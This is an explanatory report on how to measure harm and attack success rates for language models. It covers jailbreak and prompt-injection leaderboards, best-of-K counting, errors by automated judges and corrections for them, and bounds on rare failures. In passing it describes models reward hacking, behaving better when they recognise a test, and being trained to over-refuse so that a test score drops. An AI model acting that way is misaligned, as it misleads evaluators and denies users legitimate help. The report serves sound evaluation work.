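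People use "the rate" for at least three quantities, and each suits different decisions. One of these, prevalence, gives the expected number of cases in ordinary use. A developer needs it to decide which harm to work on first or whether a product is safe enough for the public.

In the threat model above, the estimand is the probability that a defined attacker succeeds. It helps testers choose between two models or two filters, because they can hold the attacker fixed while changing the system. To calculate the expected number of cases, developers would also need to know how many such attackers there are and how often they try, and they rarely know either.

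The effort needed for a first success can be counted in attempts, hours or money. This measure matters most when a single success does serious damage and the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, attackers need about 6.7 attempts on average, and just over half succeed within five. Real attackers learn from failure, so their later attempts may well be better.

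FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, bases a public ranking on this quantity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the aim as finding what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. The testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

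Those prices depend on the attacker. FAR.AI combined techniques from a list of more than 60 public ones, and ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (about 6%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) were universal jailbreaks, under the same definition of success. An attacker with a new technique might pay much less than $14,200 for the other two models, and one who knew only a few of the public techniques might pay more than $58 for Grok.

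A developer may need more than one of these quantities, depending on the question. For the medicine chatbot, prevalence measures how many parents receive a wrong dose. An attack success rate could show whether a new filter resists attempts to talk the chatbot into giving one. Effort hardly matters for the parents, who aren't trying to get a wrong answer, but it would matter if somebody wanted the chatbot's help with a poisoning.

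### Building a measure of wrong doses

The red team found that the chatbot sometimes gives wrong doses for children. "Wrong dose" is too vague a description for labeling a few hundred replies. The dose might be too low, which leaves a child in pain. It might be right for one strength of syrup and wrong for another, or the parent might never have said how old the child is.

A definition has to settle these cases. The team could say that a reply contains a wrong dose if it states a single or daily amount outside the national formulary's range for a child of the age and weight given in the conversation. Pharmacists and parents can debate this definition without knowing anything about the software. Wallach and colleagues regard that as a major benefit of systematization, because instruments such as classifiers are hard for outsiders to discuss. A parent might object, for instance, that overdoses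 and underdoses don't belong in the same count.

The labelling rule then tells the person or program doing the scoring how to apply the definition. If a conversation gives an age but no weight, the labeller uses the formulary's age band. If the reply gives a range, the labeller checks both ends. A reply that states ten times the right amount and then recommends asking a pharmacist still counts. The rule should include examples that count and near misses that don't. Two pharmacists should label the same 200 conversations before the real count begins, to show where they read the rule differently.

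The right population depends on the decision the rate will inform. In the earlier example, the same five failures were 0.1% of all sampled conversations and 20% of the 25 about children's doses. Someone estimating the number of cases a month needs the 0.1%, while someone deciding whether the chatbot should answer questions about children's doses at all needs the 20%. Because the 20% comes from only 25 conversations, its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 41%.

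If the product is already in use, the team can draw conversations at random from its logs. Before launch there are no logs, and questions from an older chatbot are a poor substitute because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, what a user types depends on what the system said before. If the old chatbot always asked for the child's weight, its logs will include many replies from parents giving one. If the new chatbot doesn't ask, those replies will make no sense when they are replayed to it.

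The team can use a language model to simulate parents instead, but it must check that they resemble real ones. If the simulated parents always stated the child's weight in kilograms, the team would miss the failures that matter here. For a measurement under attack, the team would write out *D* and *C*. It might draw 400 requests from a list of medicines, ages and ways of asking, weight common medicines more heavily, and allow one message at the product's default settings.

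Pharmacists are expensive, so the team will probably want to use a language model as the judge when there are more replies to label. The team should compare the judge's labels with the pharmacists' on the same replies, separately for ordinary questions and for attacks, because a judge that labels replies to ordinary questions accurately may mislabel replies to attacks that use role play.

Measurement theorists call agreement with another measure of the same thing convergent validity, and Wallach and colleagues describe several more checks. Labels for wrong doses shouldn't simply track labels for rude or unhelpful replies, because then the judge may be reacting to tone. If red teamers have good evidence that the chatbot fails on medicines dosed by weight, the measured rate should be higher for those medicines. The team should also consider how people will use the rate. A developer rewarded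 for lowering it could make the chatbot refuse every question about doses, which would leave parents to guess.

Suppose pharmacists find wrong doses in the replies to 60 of the attack test's 400 requests. The result is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 19%. A useful report would say that the chatbot, at default settings and with one reply per request, gave a wrong dose for 15% of requests from a stated list, as judged by a stated rule. Shortening this to "fails 15% of the time" leaves out those conditions and allows the misreadings that the earlier steps were meant to prevent.

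The interval also assumes that the 400 requests are independent. If the team wrote 40 templates and made ten versions of each by changing the medicine, all ten versions may succeed or fail together. If they always do, the data amount to 6 successes in 40, and the interval widens to between about 6% and 30%.

### What some existing instruments measure

Magooda and colleagues (2023) described an early automated version of this process at Microsoft. A language model played the user in conversations aimed at a particular harm, and GPT-4 labelled the transcripts using written guidelines. The resulting harm rate describes simulated conversations that Microsoft steered towards the harm, so it doesn't measure how often the harm occurs in real use.

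Unlike Petri, which explores many behaviours at once, Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, starts from a description of one behaviour. It generates scenarios designed to bring that behaviour out and reports how often it appears. The rate applies to the scenarios Bloom's model writes from the description, so two teams that describe "flattery" differently will get rates for different populations of scenarios.

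AILuminate is closer to a conventional exam. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products. MLCommons, the consortium behind it, says version 1.0 tests systems with potentially harmful prompts under normal conditions, meaning without jailbreaks. Its grades are relative to a reference system, and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* defines "Very Good" as somewhat better than that reference. A grade therefore shows how a system compares with others on a set of hazardous prompts, but nobody can work out from it how many users will receive a harmful reply.

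MLCommons has added a benchmark that applies publicly known jailbreaks and reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's performance with and without them. In the terms of the threat model, the two tests use the same success criterion and differ mainly in the attacker's conditions. The gap is therefore a coherent comparison, provided the judge is as accurate on replies to jailbreaks as on other replies. All 39 models that MLCommons tested performed worse with the jailbreaks than without them.

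Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and its numbers don't all measure the same kind of thing. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. One scenario out of 25 would be 4%, so the 0.8% presumably comes from repeated runs or partial scores. These rates describe the 25 scenarios, so they don't show that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on most of the work its users give it.

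For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes, iAfrica reports that Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks", and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* says the 15 attacks were different. The figures therefore resemble best-of-15 rates, except that the attack varies between attempts as well as the response. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the same 2.3% as an attack success rate but omits the 15 attacks. Comparing that figure with a one-attempt rate from another test would be the same mistake as comparing two-year survival with three-year survival.

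The number of attacks also affects how far apart the models seem. If each of the 15 attacks had the same independent chance of working, Argon's 2.3% would correspond to about one success in 650 attacks and Nemotron's 94.3% to about one in six. Nemotron looks about 40 times as vulnerable as Argon over 15 attacks, but on this assumption it would be about 110 times as vulnerable per attack.

### What a fixed test misses

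A fixed test misses harms that its designers didn't list and harms that its format can't elicit. Cisco (2026), which runs a rival leaderboard, says that AILuminate and similar benchmarks use single messages by design and therefore understate the risk from repeated attempts. A chatbot that gives the right dose at first but a wrong one when a worried parent insists would pass a single-message test.

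Tests also become less useful over time. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to last years are "saturated in months". That warning is about tests of ability, but a safety test also loses value once nearly every model passes, because it can no longer rank the models and the few remaining failures may be labelling errors. If test prompts leak into training data, a model can also learn to refuse them without becoming safer on similar prompts.

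Old attacks are an especially weak test of new models. NIST reports that in a red-teaming competition, attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. A benchmark built from attacks on less robust models may therefore make a more robust one look almost invulnerable. NIST recommends competitions partly because people keep inventing attacks that a static list doesn't contain.

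A different problem arises when a model can tell an artificial scenario from real use and behaves better in the artificial one. The measured rate is then correct for tests but a poor estimate for anything else. Writing more scenarios in the same style won't help. Anthropic's attempt to make Petri's scenarios more realistic addressed this problem, but it also showed that changing the scenarios can by itself change the scores.

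Replacing test items every few months deals with leaks and ageing but makes scores harder to compare over time. A team can keep some old items and run them and the new ones on the same model to see how much of a change in the score comes from the new items. The team also needs to keep red teaming to find harms that aren't on the list.

### If one working attack is enough

A security specialist may object that averages measure the wrong thing. An attacker who wants to steal a company's data needs only one attack that works, even if 97% of attempts fail, and can then reuse or sell it.

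A month-long competition in 2025, run by Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute, strongly supports the objection. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, an average of 3.4%. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, the speaker said that red teamers had broken every agent, regardless of the model it used or the policy they targeted. Attacks also transferred from one model to another 15 to 50% of the time. Someone who saw only the 3.4% average could have concluded that the agents were fairly safe.

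The objection is right about one-shot averages, but the 100% is also a rate. It is the share of agents that a paid crowd broke at least once in a month, with an average of about 82,000 attempts per model. Even if each attempt had only a one in 10,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 82,000 attempts would be above 99.9%. Agents hundreds of times harder to break than these would also have scored 100%, so a developer couldn't use the figure to tell whether a new defence had helped.

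A developer who worries about determined attackers should therefore measure best-of-*K* success if the attacker can make *K* attempts, or the cost of a first success if the attacker has a budget, rather than an average over single attempts. For either measure, the developer must still decide what counts as success, what the attacker knows and which goals matter. In FAR.AI's results, the attacker's skill alone moved the success rate on Grok 4.5 from 6% to 77%, so "worst case" is ambiguous unless it is defined.

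A system's vulnerability to the strongest possible attack is well defined, but testing can only show that it is at least as great as the system's vulnerability to the strongest attack found so far. Dijkstra's argument about the multiplier applies even more strongly here, because an attacker chooses the inputs and looks for the cases that the testers missed.

Chouldechova and colleagues recognise that many red-team exercises serve as a "type of 'existence proof'", which yields examples of undesirable behaviour and uncovers unforeseen problems. Their argument for measurement concerns only exercises whose results people compare as rates. But even an existence proof needs a definition of the harm. Without one, any dispute about a dose the chatbot gave will start with whether it was a mistake.

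## Experiments on attack success rates and on the judges that score them

The same system can have a different attack success rate if the tester counts attempts differently, swaps the test prompts or uses another judge. Several groups have measured the size of these effects. Many of their experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024 that anyone can download, so the rates are out of date, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any model.

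### One response against 392

The published comparison with *K* = 392 comes from a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested their own attack against an established one on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported ASRs of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for the established one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were calculated differently. For the established attack, Huang and colleagues sampled one response per goal, so 0.31 is a one-shot rate. For their own, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response and the judge ruled on that one, which makes 0.89 close to a best-of-392 rate.

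The size of the advantage is given by the formula for best-of-*K* success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the chance that a single response succeeds and (1 − *p*)^*K* is the chance that all *K* independent responses fail. With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. A prompt that fails 99 times in 100 is therefore almost certain to count as a success, although it is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt.

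This doesn't mean that the established attack is better. A fair comparison of best-of-392 rates would give it 392 attempts as well, and 0.89 and 0.31 aren't enough to tell which attack would then have the higher rate.

Huang and colleagues had also claimed that some settings make models more vulnerable, including temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 prompts and sampled 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot ASR rose more noticeably, so the settings matter somewhat for that model.

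The best-of-49 rate can rise while the average stays the same. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, and these changes cancel in the average. Over 49 attempts, the gains outweigh the losses. A prompt whose chance falls from 90% to 50% will still almost certainly succeed at least once, while one whose chance rises from zero to 5% will succeed at least once about 92% of the time.

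Repetition can also make a sophisticated attack look more effective than it is. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal, and compared them with a baseline of plain requests sent once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the baseline ASR was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 requests, unmodified, 50 times each at a high temperature, and the ASR was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses. They recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-*K* rate for a new attack first show that it beats sending the plain request *K* times.

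Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 0.83 doesn't show how current models respond to repeated requests. The result is about the metric. A reader who saw 0.31 in one paper and 0.83 in another could easily think the papers described different models.

Readers often can't check which counting rule a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the released code often left out the calculation. Researchers can convert one kind of rate into another only if they log the individual attempts.

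### Requests that break no rule

Chouldechova and colleagues audited these 160 requests and found only one clear policy violation among the ten on political activities. Chu and colleagues had reported an attack success rate (ASR) above 0.80 for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit prohibition. In some other categories, including adult content, plain requests sent once had ASRs of 0.8 to 0.94.

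Chu and colleagues published sample answers from Llama 3 that show what can count as such a "success". Llama 3 refused the one clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. When asked whether it could write campaign materials for various demographic groups, it offered to help, requested more details and assumed that the user meant a marketing campaign. When asked for persuasive telephone scripts, it supplied a template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. A judge that checks only for refusals would count both answers as successful attacks.

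When a test set labels harmless requests as harmful, a model can score better by refusing too much. Suppose 40 of 100 requests labeled harmful are harmless, and a model answers those 40 and refuses the rest. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 40%. If its developer then trains it to refuse anything that mentions elections or adult websites, the ASR drops to zero, but nobody is safer and people with reasonable questions about those topics no longer get answers.

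Harmless requests in a test set distort the results less when testers compare two attacks on the same model, because both attacks are tested on the same requests. But nearly every attack will "succeed" on the harmless requests, which makes strong and weak attacks look more alike than they are.

### How a judge's errors enter the rate

A judge can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. As before, α is the true probability that a response is harmful.

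The flagged responses are a mixture. A response is harmful with probability α, and the judge then flags it with probability TPR. It is harmless with probability 1 − α, and the judge then flags it with probability FPR. Adding the two gives

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where E(ASR) is the expected value of the ASR, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test. It equals α only if the judge makes no errors or the errors happen to cancel. A larger test brings the ASR closer to E(ASR), which may be some distance from α.

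Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. Half of each system's responses are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. This table shows the error rates their figures imply, calculated for 1,000 responses per system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 380 of 500 (TPR 0.76) | 450 of 500 (TPR 0.90) |
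| Harmless responses flagged | 80 of 500 (FPR 0.16) | 150 of 500 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B appears to be 14 points worse, and with 1,000 responses from each system, the difference would be highly statistically significant. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not help, because it is 80% for both.

Real judges do treat systems differently. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive safe way of replying that both of their judges often mistook for harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. In another comparison they published, the ranking depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

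The formula applies to one response per goal. Under a best-of-*K* rule, every extra harmless response is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge flags 2% of harmless responses, independently of one another, a system that never produces anything harmful has a best-of-50 ASR of about 64%. High temperatures may make this worse, because they tend to produce garbled text. Huang and colleagues found that their judge flagged some responses that contained only special placeholder symbols, and had to filter them out. Part of the 0.83 for repeated plain requests could therefore be judge error too.

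### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows the two error rates can rearrange the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled.

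*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the correction requires, at minimum, that the judge's TPR and FPR differ. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts don't help distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, the division magnifies small errors. With a gap of 0.1, an ASR that is off by 2 percentage points by chance puts α off by 20. The formula can also return a negative probability, for example when a judge with an FPR of 3% happens to flag 2% of the responses.

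The correction also fails when the error rates come from a different system. Applying system A's error rates to system B's ASR gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 0.73, which is further from the true value of 0.50 than the raw 0.60 is.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a judge marking exam answers as correct or incorrect ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which the gap between its true positive and false positive rates was about 0.09,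 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide.

Checking that the error rates look similar doesn't always prevent this. On mathematics questions the two models were almost exactly level, and their error rates were close enough that the difference could be chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler got better results from a method that starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's scores only to adjust them. When the judge is poor, the method relies mostly on the labels. In biology it put the right model ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

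A tester can also have people check both kinds of verdict. Suppose a language model judges the medicine chatbot's replies to the 400 attack requests and flags 60. Pharmacists read all 60 and confirm 54. They also read a random 100 of the 340 unflagged replies and find 5 wrong doses, which suggests about 17 in all 340. Adding these to the 54 confirmed cases gives an estimate of 71 in 400, or about 18%. Finding 5 in a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from about 6 to 38 missed cases, so the true figure probably lies between 15% and 23%. Pharmacists who read only the flagged replies would report 54 in 400, or 13.5%, and would not know how many wrong doses the judge had missed.

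### Eight evaluators, the same responses

To isolate the effect of the judge, testers have to score the same responses with different judges. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, using 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. They ran two attacks on each of two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and scored each of the 2,080 responses with eight evaluators from published red-teaming papers: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four judge prompts for GPT-4o.

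Wan also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks by hand, without seeing the evaluators' verdicts, and counted 48 successes (22 for Llama-2 and 26 for Llama-3). The table compares the evaluators' verdicts with these labels, using kappa (κ) to measure agreement beyond chance.

| Evaluator | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | Harmful responses flagged, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 | κ |
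|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 41 | 27 | .69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 45 | 20 | .79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 27 | 6 | .65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 13 | 45 | .21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 32 | 16 | .65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 38 | 12 | .76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 41 | 24 | .71 |
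| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 39 | 8 | .81 |

The ASRs run from 1.9% to 7.7%, a fourfold range. Raw agreement with the human labels would hide most of the differences, since nearly all the responses were harmless. OpenAI Moderation matched the human labels on 960 of the 1,040 responses (92%), while a judge that never flagged anything would have matched on 992 (95%).

An accurate ASR doesn't prove that the judge is accurate either. The GPT-4o scale without criteria gives an ASR of 4.6% over the two models together, the same as the human labels. But it missed 16 of the 48 harmful responses and flagged 16 harmless ones, errors that cancelled here and might not on another model.

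The human labels show little difference in vulnerability between Llama-2 and Llama-3, and six of the eight evaluators score the two models within a point of each other. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-2 look more vulnerable, but the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. OpenAI Moderation makes Llama-3 look more vulnerable, and that difference is significant.

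Wan and colleagues traced both gaps to the judges. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes but only 5 of Llama-2's 22. Fourteen of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which is given only the response, not the request, flagged 34 harmless Llama-3 responses. The phrase list identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, so mentioning a bomb may have been enough to get a response flagged.

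Correcting these counts with error rates pooled over both models leaves the models in the wrong order and widens the gap between them. The HarmBench classifier's pooled TPR is 56% and its pooled FPR is 0.6%. With these rates, the formula gives 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3, a gap of 4.5 percentage points, up from 2.5 before the correction.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes-or-no judge with criteria treated it as parody. Under Wan's labelling rule, fake news counts as harmful only if it could cause harm, but any real steps towards a weapon or a hack count even if they wouldn't work. Someone with a different rule would label some of the 1,040 responses differently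 and might prefer another evaluator.

Other disagreements are plain errors. The list of 37 refusal phrases includes "never" and "is not", so a detailed and dangerous answer that contains "never" counts as a refusal. The cutoff also affects the ASR. On the scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gives an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some published papers do, gives 1.3%.

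Every evaluator scored the other attack 58 to 91 points higher than the one that Wan labelled. The choice of judge is unlikely to reverse a gap that large, but it can easily produce or hide a gap of two or three points.

One person labelled the responses in this experiment, following a rule written after a pilot round. The models are old and small, the requests are all in English and come from one list, and all four judge prompts used the same model. The error rates are also imprecise because there were only 48 successes. The judge with the highest agreement flagged 39 of them (81%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 90%). These limits don't weaken the finding that published evaluators give different rates for identical responses, but the ranking of the eight may not hold elsewhere.

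### Other checks of judges against people

Since late 2025, other researchers have compared judges with human labels, and the judges' errors don't consistently overstate or understate attack success. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, every error that the human check found was a false success, in which the judge marked an attack as successful although the agent never carried out the required action. One judge agreed with the human labels on 94% of its sample and another on 98%. Because each sample was split evenly between judged successes and judged failures, and all the errors were among the successes, about 12% and 4% of the judged successes were wrong.

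The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) missed 26 of the responses that two experts considered unsafe and wrongly flagged 10 others, out of 270 in total, so the reported ASRs are probably too low. The study gives a "false negative rate" of 9.6% and a "false positive rate" of 3.7%, but these are shares of all 270 responses. The correction formula needs the missed responses as a share of the unsafe ones and the wrongly flagged responses as a share of the safe ones. The study's figures imply that each of these rates is about 13%.

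A judge's errors can also nearly cancel out. For *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), three people labelled 375 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the majority on 344 of them, or about 92%. It wrongly flagged 12 responses and missed 19, so its ASR was 62%, compared with 64% from the human labels. The two figures' closeness depends on the high success rate. With the same false positive and false negative rates, a system with a true ASR of 5% would score about 13%.

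*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the bleakest results, based on 6,642 human labels of responses from four open-weight models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

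That figure and the 92% agreement describe different selections of responses, so they conflict less than they seem to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* sent its human labellers only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted the budget. Removing easy cases like these can greatly change a judge's measured accuracy, as data from Wan and colleagues show. All eight of their evaluators rejected the same 918 of the 1,040 responses. OpenAI Moderation judged 92% of the full set correctly, but only about a third of the remaining 122.

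Near-chance accuracy on hard cases still matters because those cases decide the ASR. The researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful, and the ranking of attacks changed. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request went from the highest ASR to the lowest. This fits the calculation for best-of-*K* rates, where each extra attempt adds a chance of a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. But multiplying by precision corrects only for false alarms. Nobody labelled the unflagged responses, so how much harm the first judge missed is unknown and may differ between attacks.

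Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, labelled 600 responses from much newer models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5). The leaderboard counts a response as a successful jailbreak only if three automated evaluators all accept it. As one might expect, this strict rule wrongly accepted few of the failed jailbreaks (2.3%) but missed many of the successful ones (23.6%). It missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cyber security.

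Because the evaluators that score attacks miss some successful responses, the leaderboard's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak is stricter than it looks. If the overall error rates applied to every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the threshold. In biology, even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. Some attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass in biology, so the evaluators presumably miss fewer responses to the strongest attacks. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber security.

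The 23.6% figure is probably too low for ordinary test runs. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues labelled equal numbers of responses that the evaluators had accepted and rejected. Most test runs contain many more rejections than acceptances, and some of those rejections may be missed jailbreaks. A tester using these error rates in the correction formula would first have to reweight the sample to match the real proportions.

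### What a standard benchmark fixes

Standard benchmarks are an obvious way to make attack success rates comparable. HarmBench fixes the requests, the length of the responses and the judge, and JailbreakBench also specifies how much access the attacker has to the model. If all researchers followed one of these benchmarks, they would not compare results from 392 responses with results from one, and readers could see which counting rule produced a rate.

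Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same judge to compare systems isn't enough, because its error rates can differ between them. For example, Wan and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier, the official judge of a standard benchmark, with its official prompt. It missed 62% of the successful attacks for one model and 23% for the other.

The rule that testers should fix response length has a similar weakness. HarmBench recommends it after finding that ASR falls as responses get longer. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that extra text at the end of a harmful response makes it harmless, unless that text retracts what came before. They think it more likely that the judge's error rates vary with length. If so, fixing the length tests every model under the same condition but leaves the judge's error rates at that length unknown.

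Attackers can also optimise against a fixed judge. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts, and it may elicit harmless responses that judges score as harmful. On this attack's outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the tested judges had an AUROC of 0.48, meaning it scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one only 48% of the time. Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

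Benchmark designers can drop requests that are difficult to judge. The same researchers did this and kept 41 requests, on which judges averaged 70% accuracy. The resulting ASR is easier to trust but covers a narrower set of harms. Subtle propaganda is probably harder to judge than explicit violence, so a benchmark built this way is likely to contain less propaganda.

Checking the judge on each new system avoids that loss but takes continual work. FAR.AI's check is among the most detailed, and it publishes error rates for each model and domain. But the responses that people labelled to check the evaluators came from Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while the July 2026 leaderboard ranks Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only ranked model for which people have checked the evaluators' verdicts.

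## Rare harms: what zero failures or a list of failures can tell

A test with no failures has a failure rate of 0%, but the system's true rate may be higher. Suppose the pharmacists who read 5,000 random conversations with the medicine chatbot had found no wrong doses. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 has about a 61% chance of containing no wrong doses.

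### The rule of three

A clean test does put an upper bound on the rate. If each trial has an independent probability *p* of failing, the chance that all *n* trials are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls as *p* rises, so we can look for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

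*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, zero failures in *n* independent trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The table applies the rule to a product that handles 100 million queries a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful replies a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 173 | 577,000 |
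| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 60,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

To exclude a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, a team therefore needs about 300,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs about 474,000 trials to exclude the same rate.

Even a one-in-a-million rate of harmful replies adds up to a lot of harm in a popular product. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. The model would produce one harmful reply a day on average, although about 37% of days would have none.

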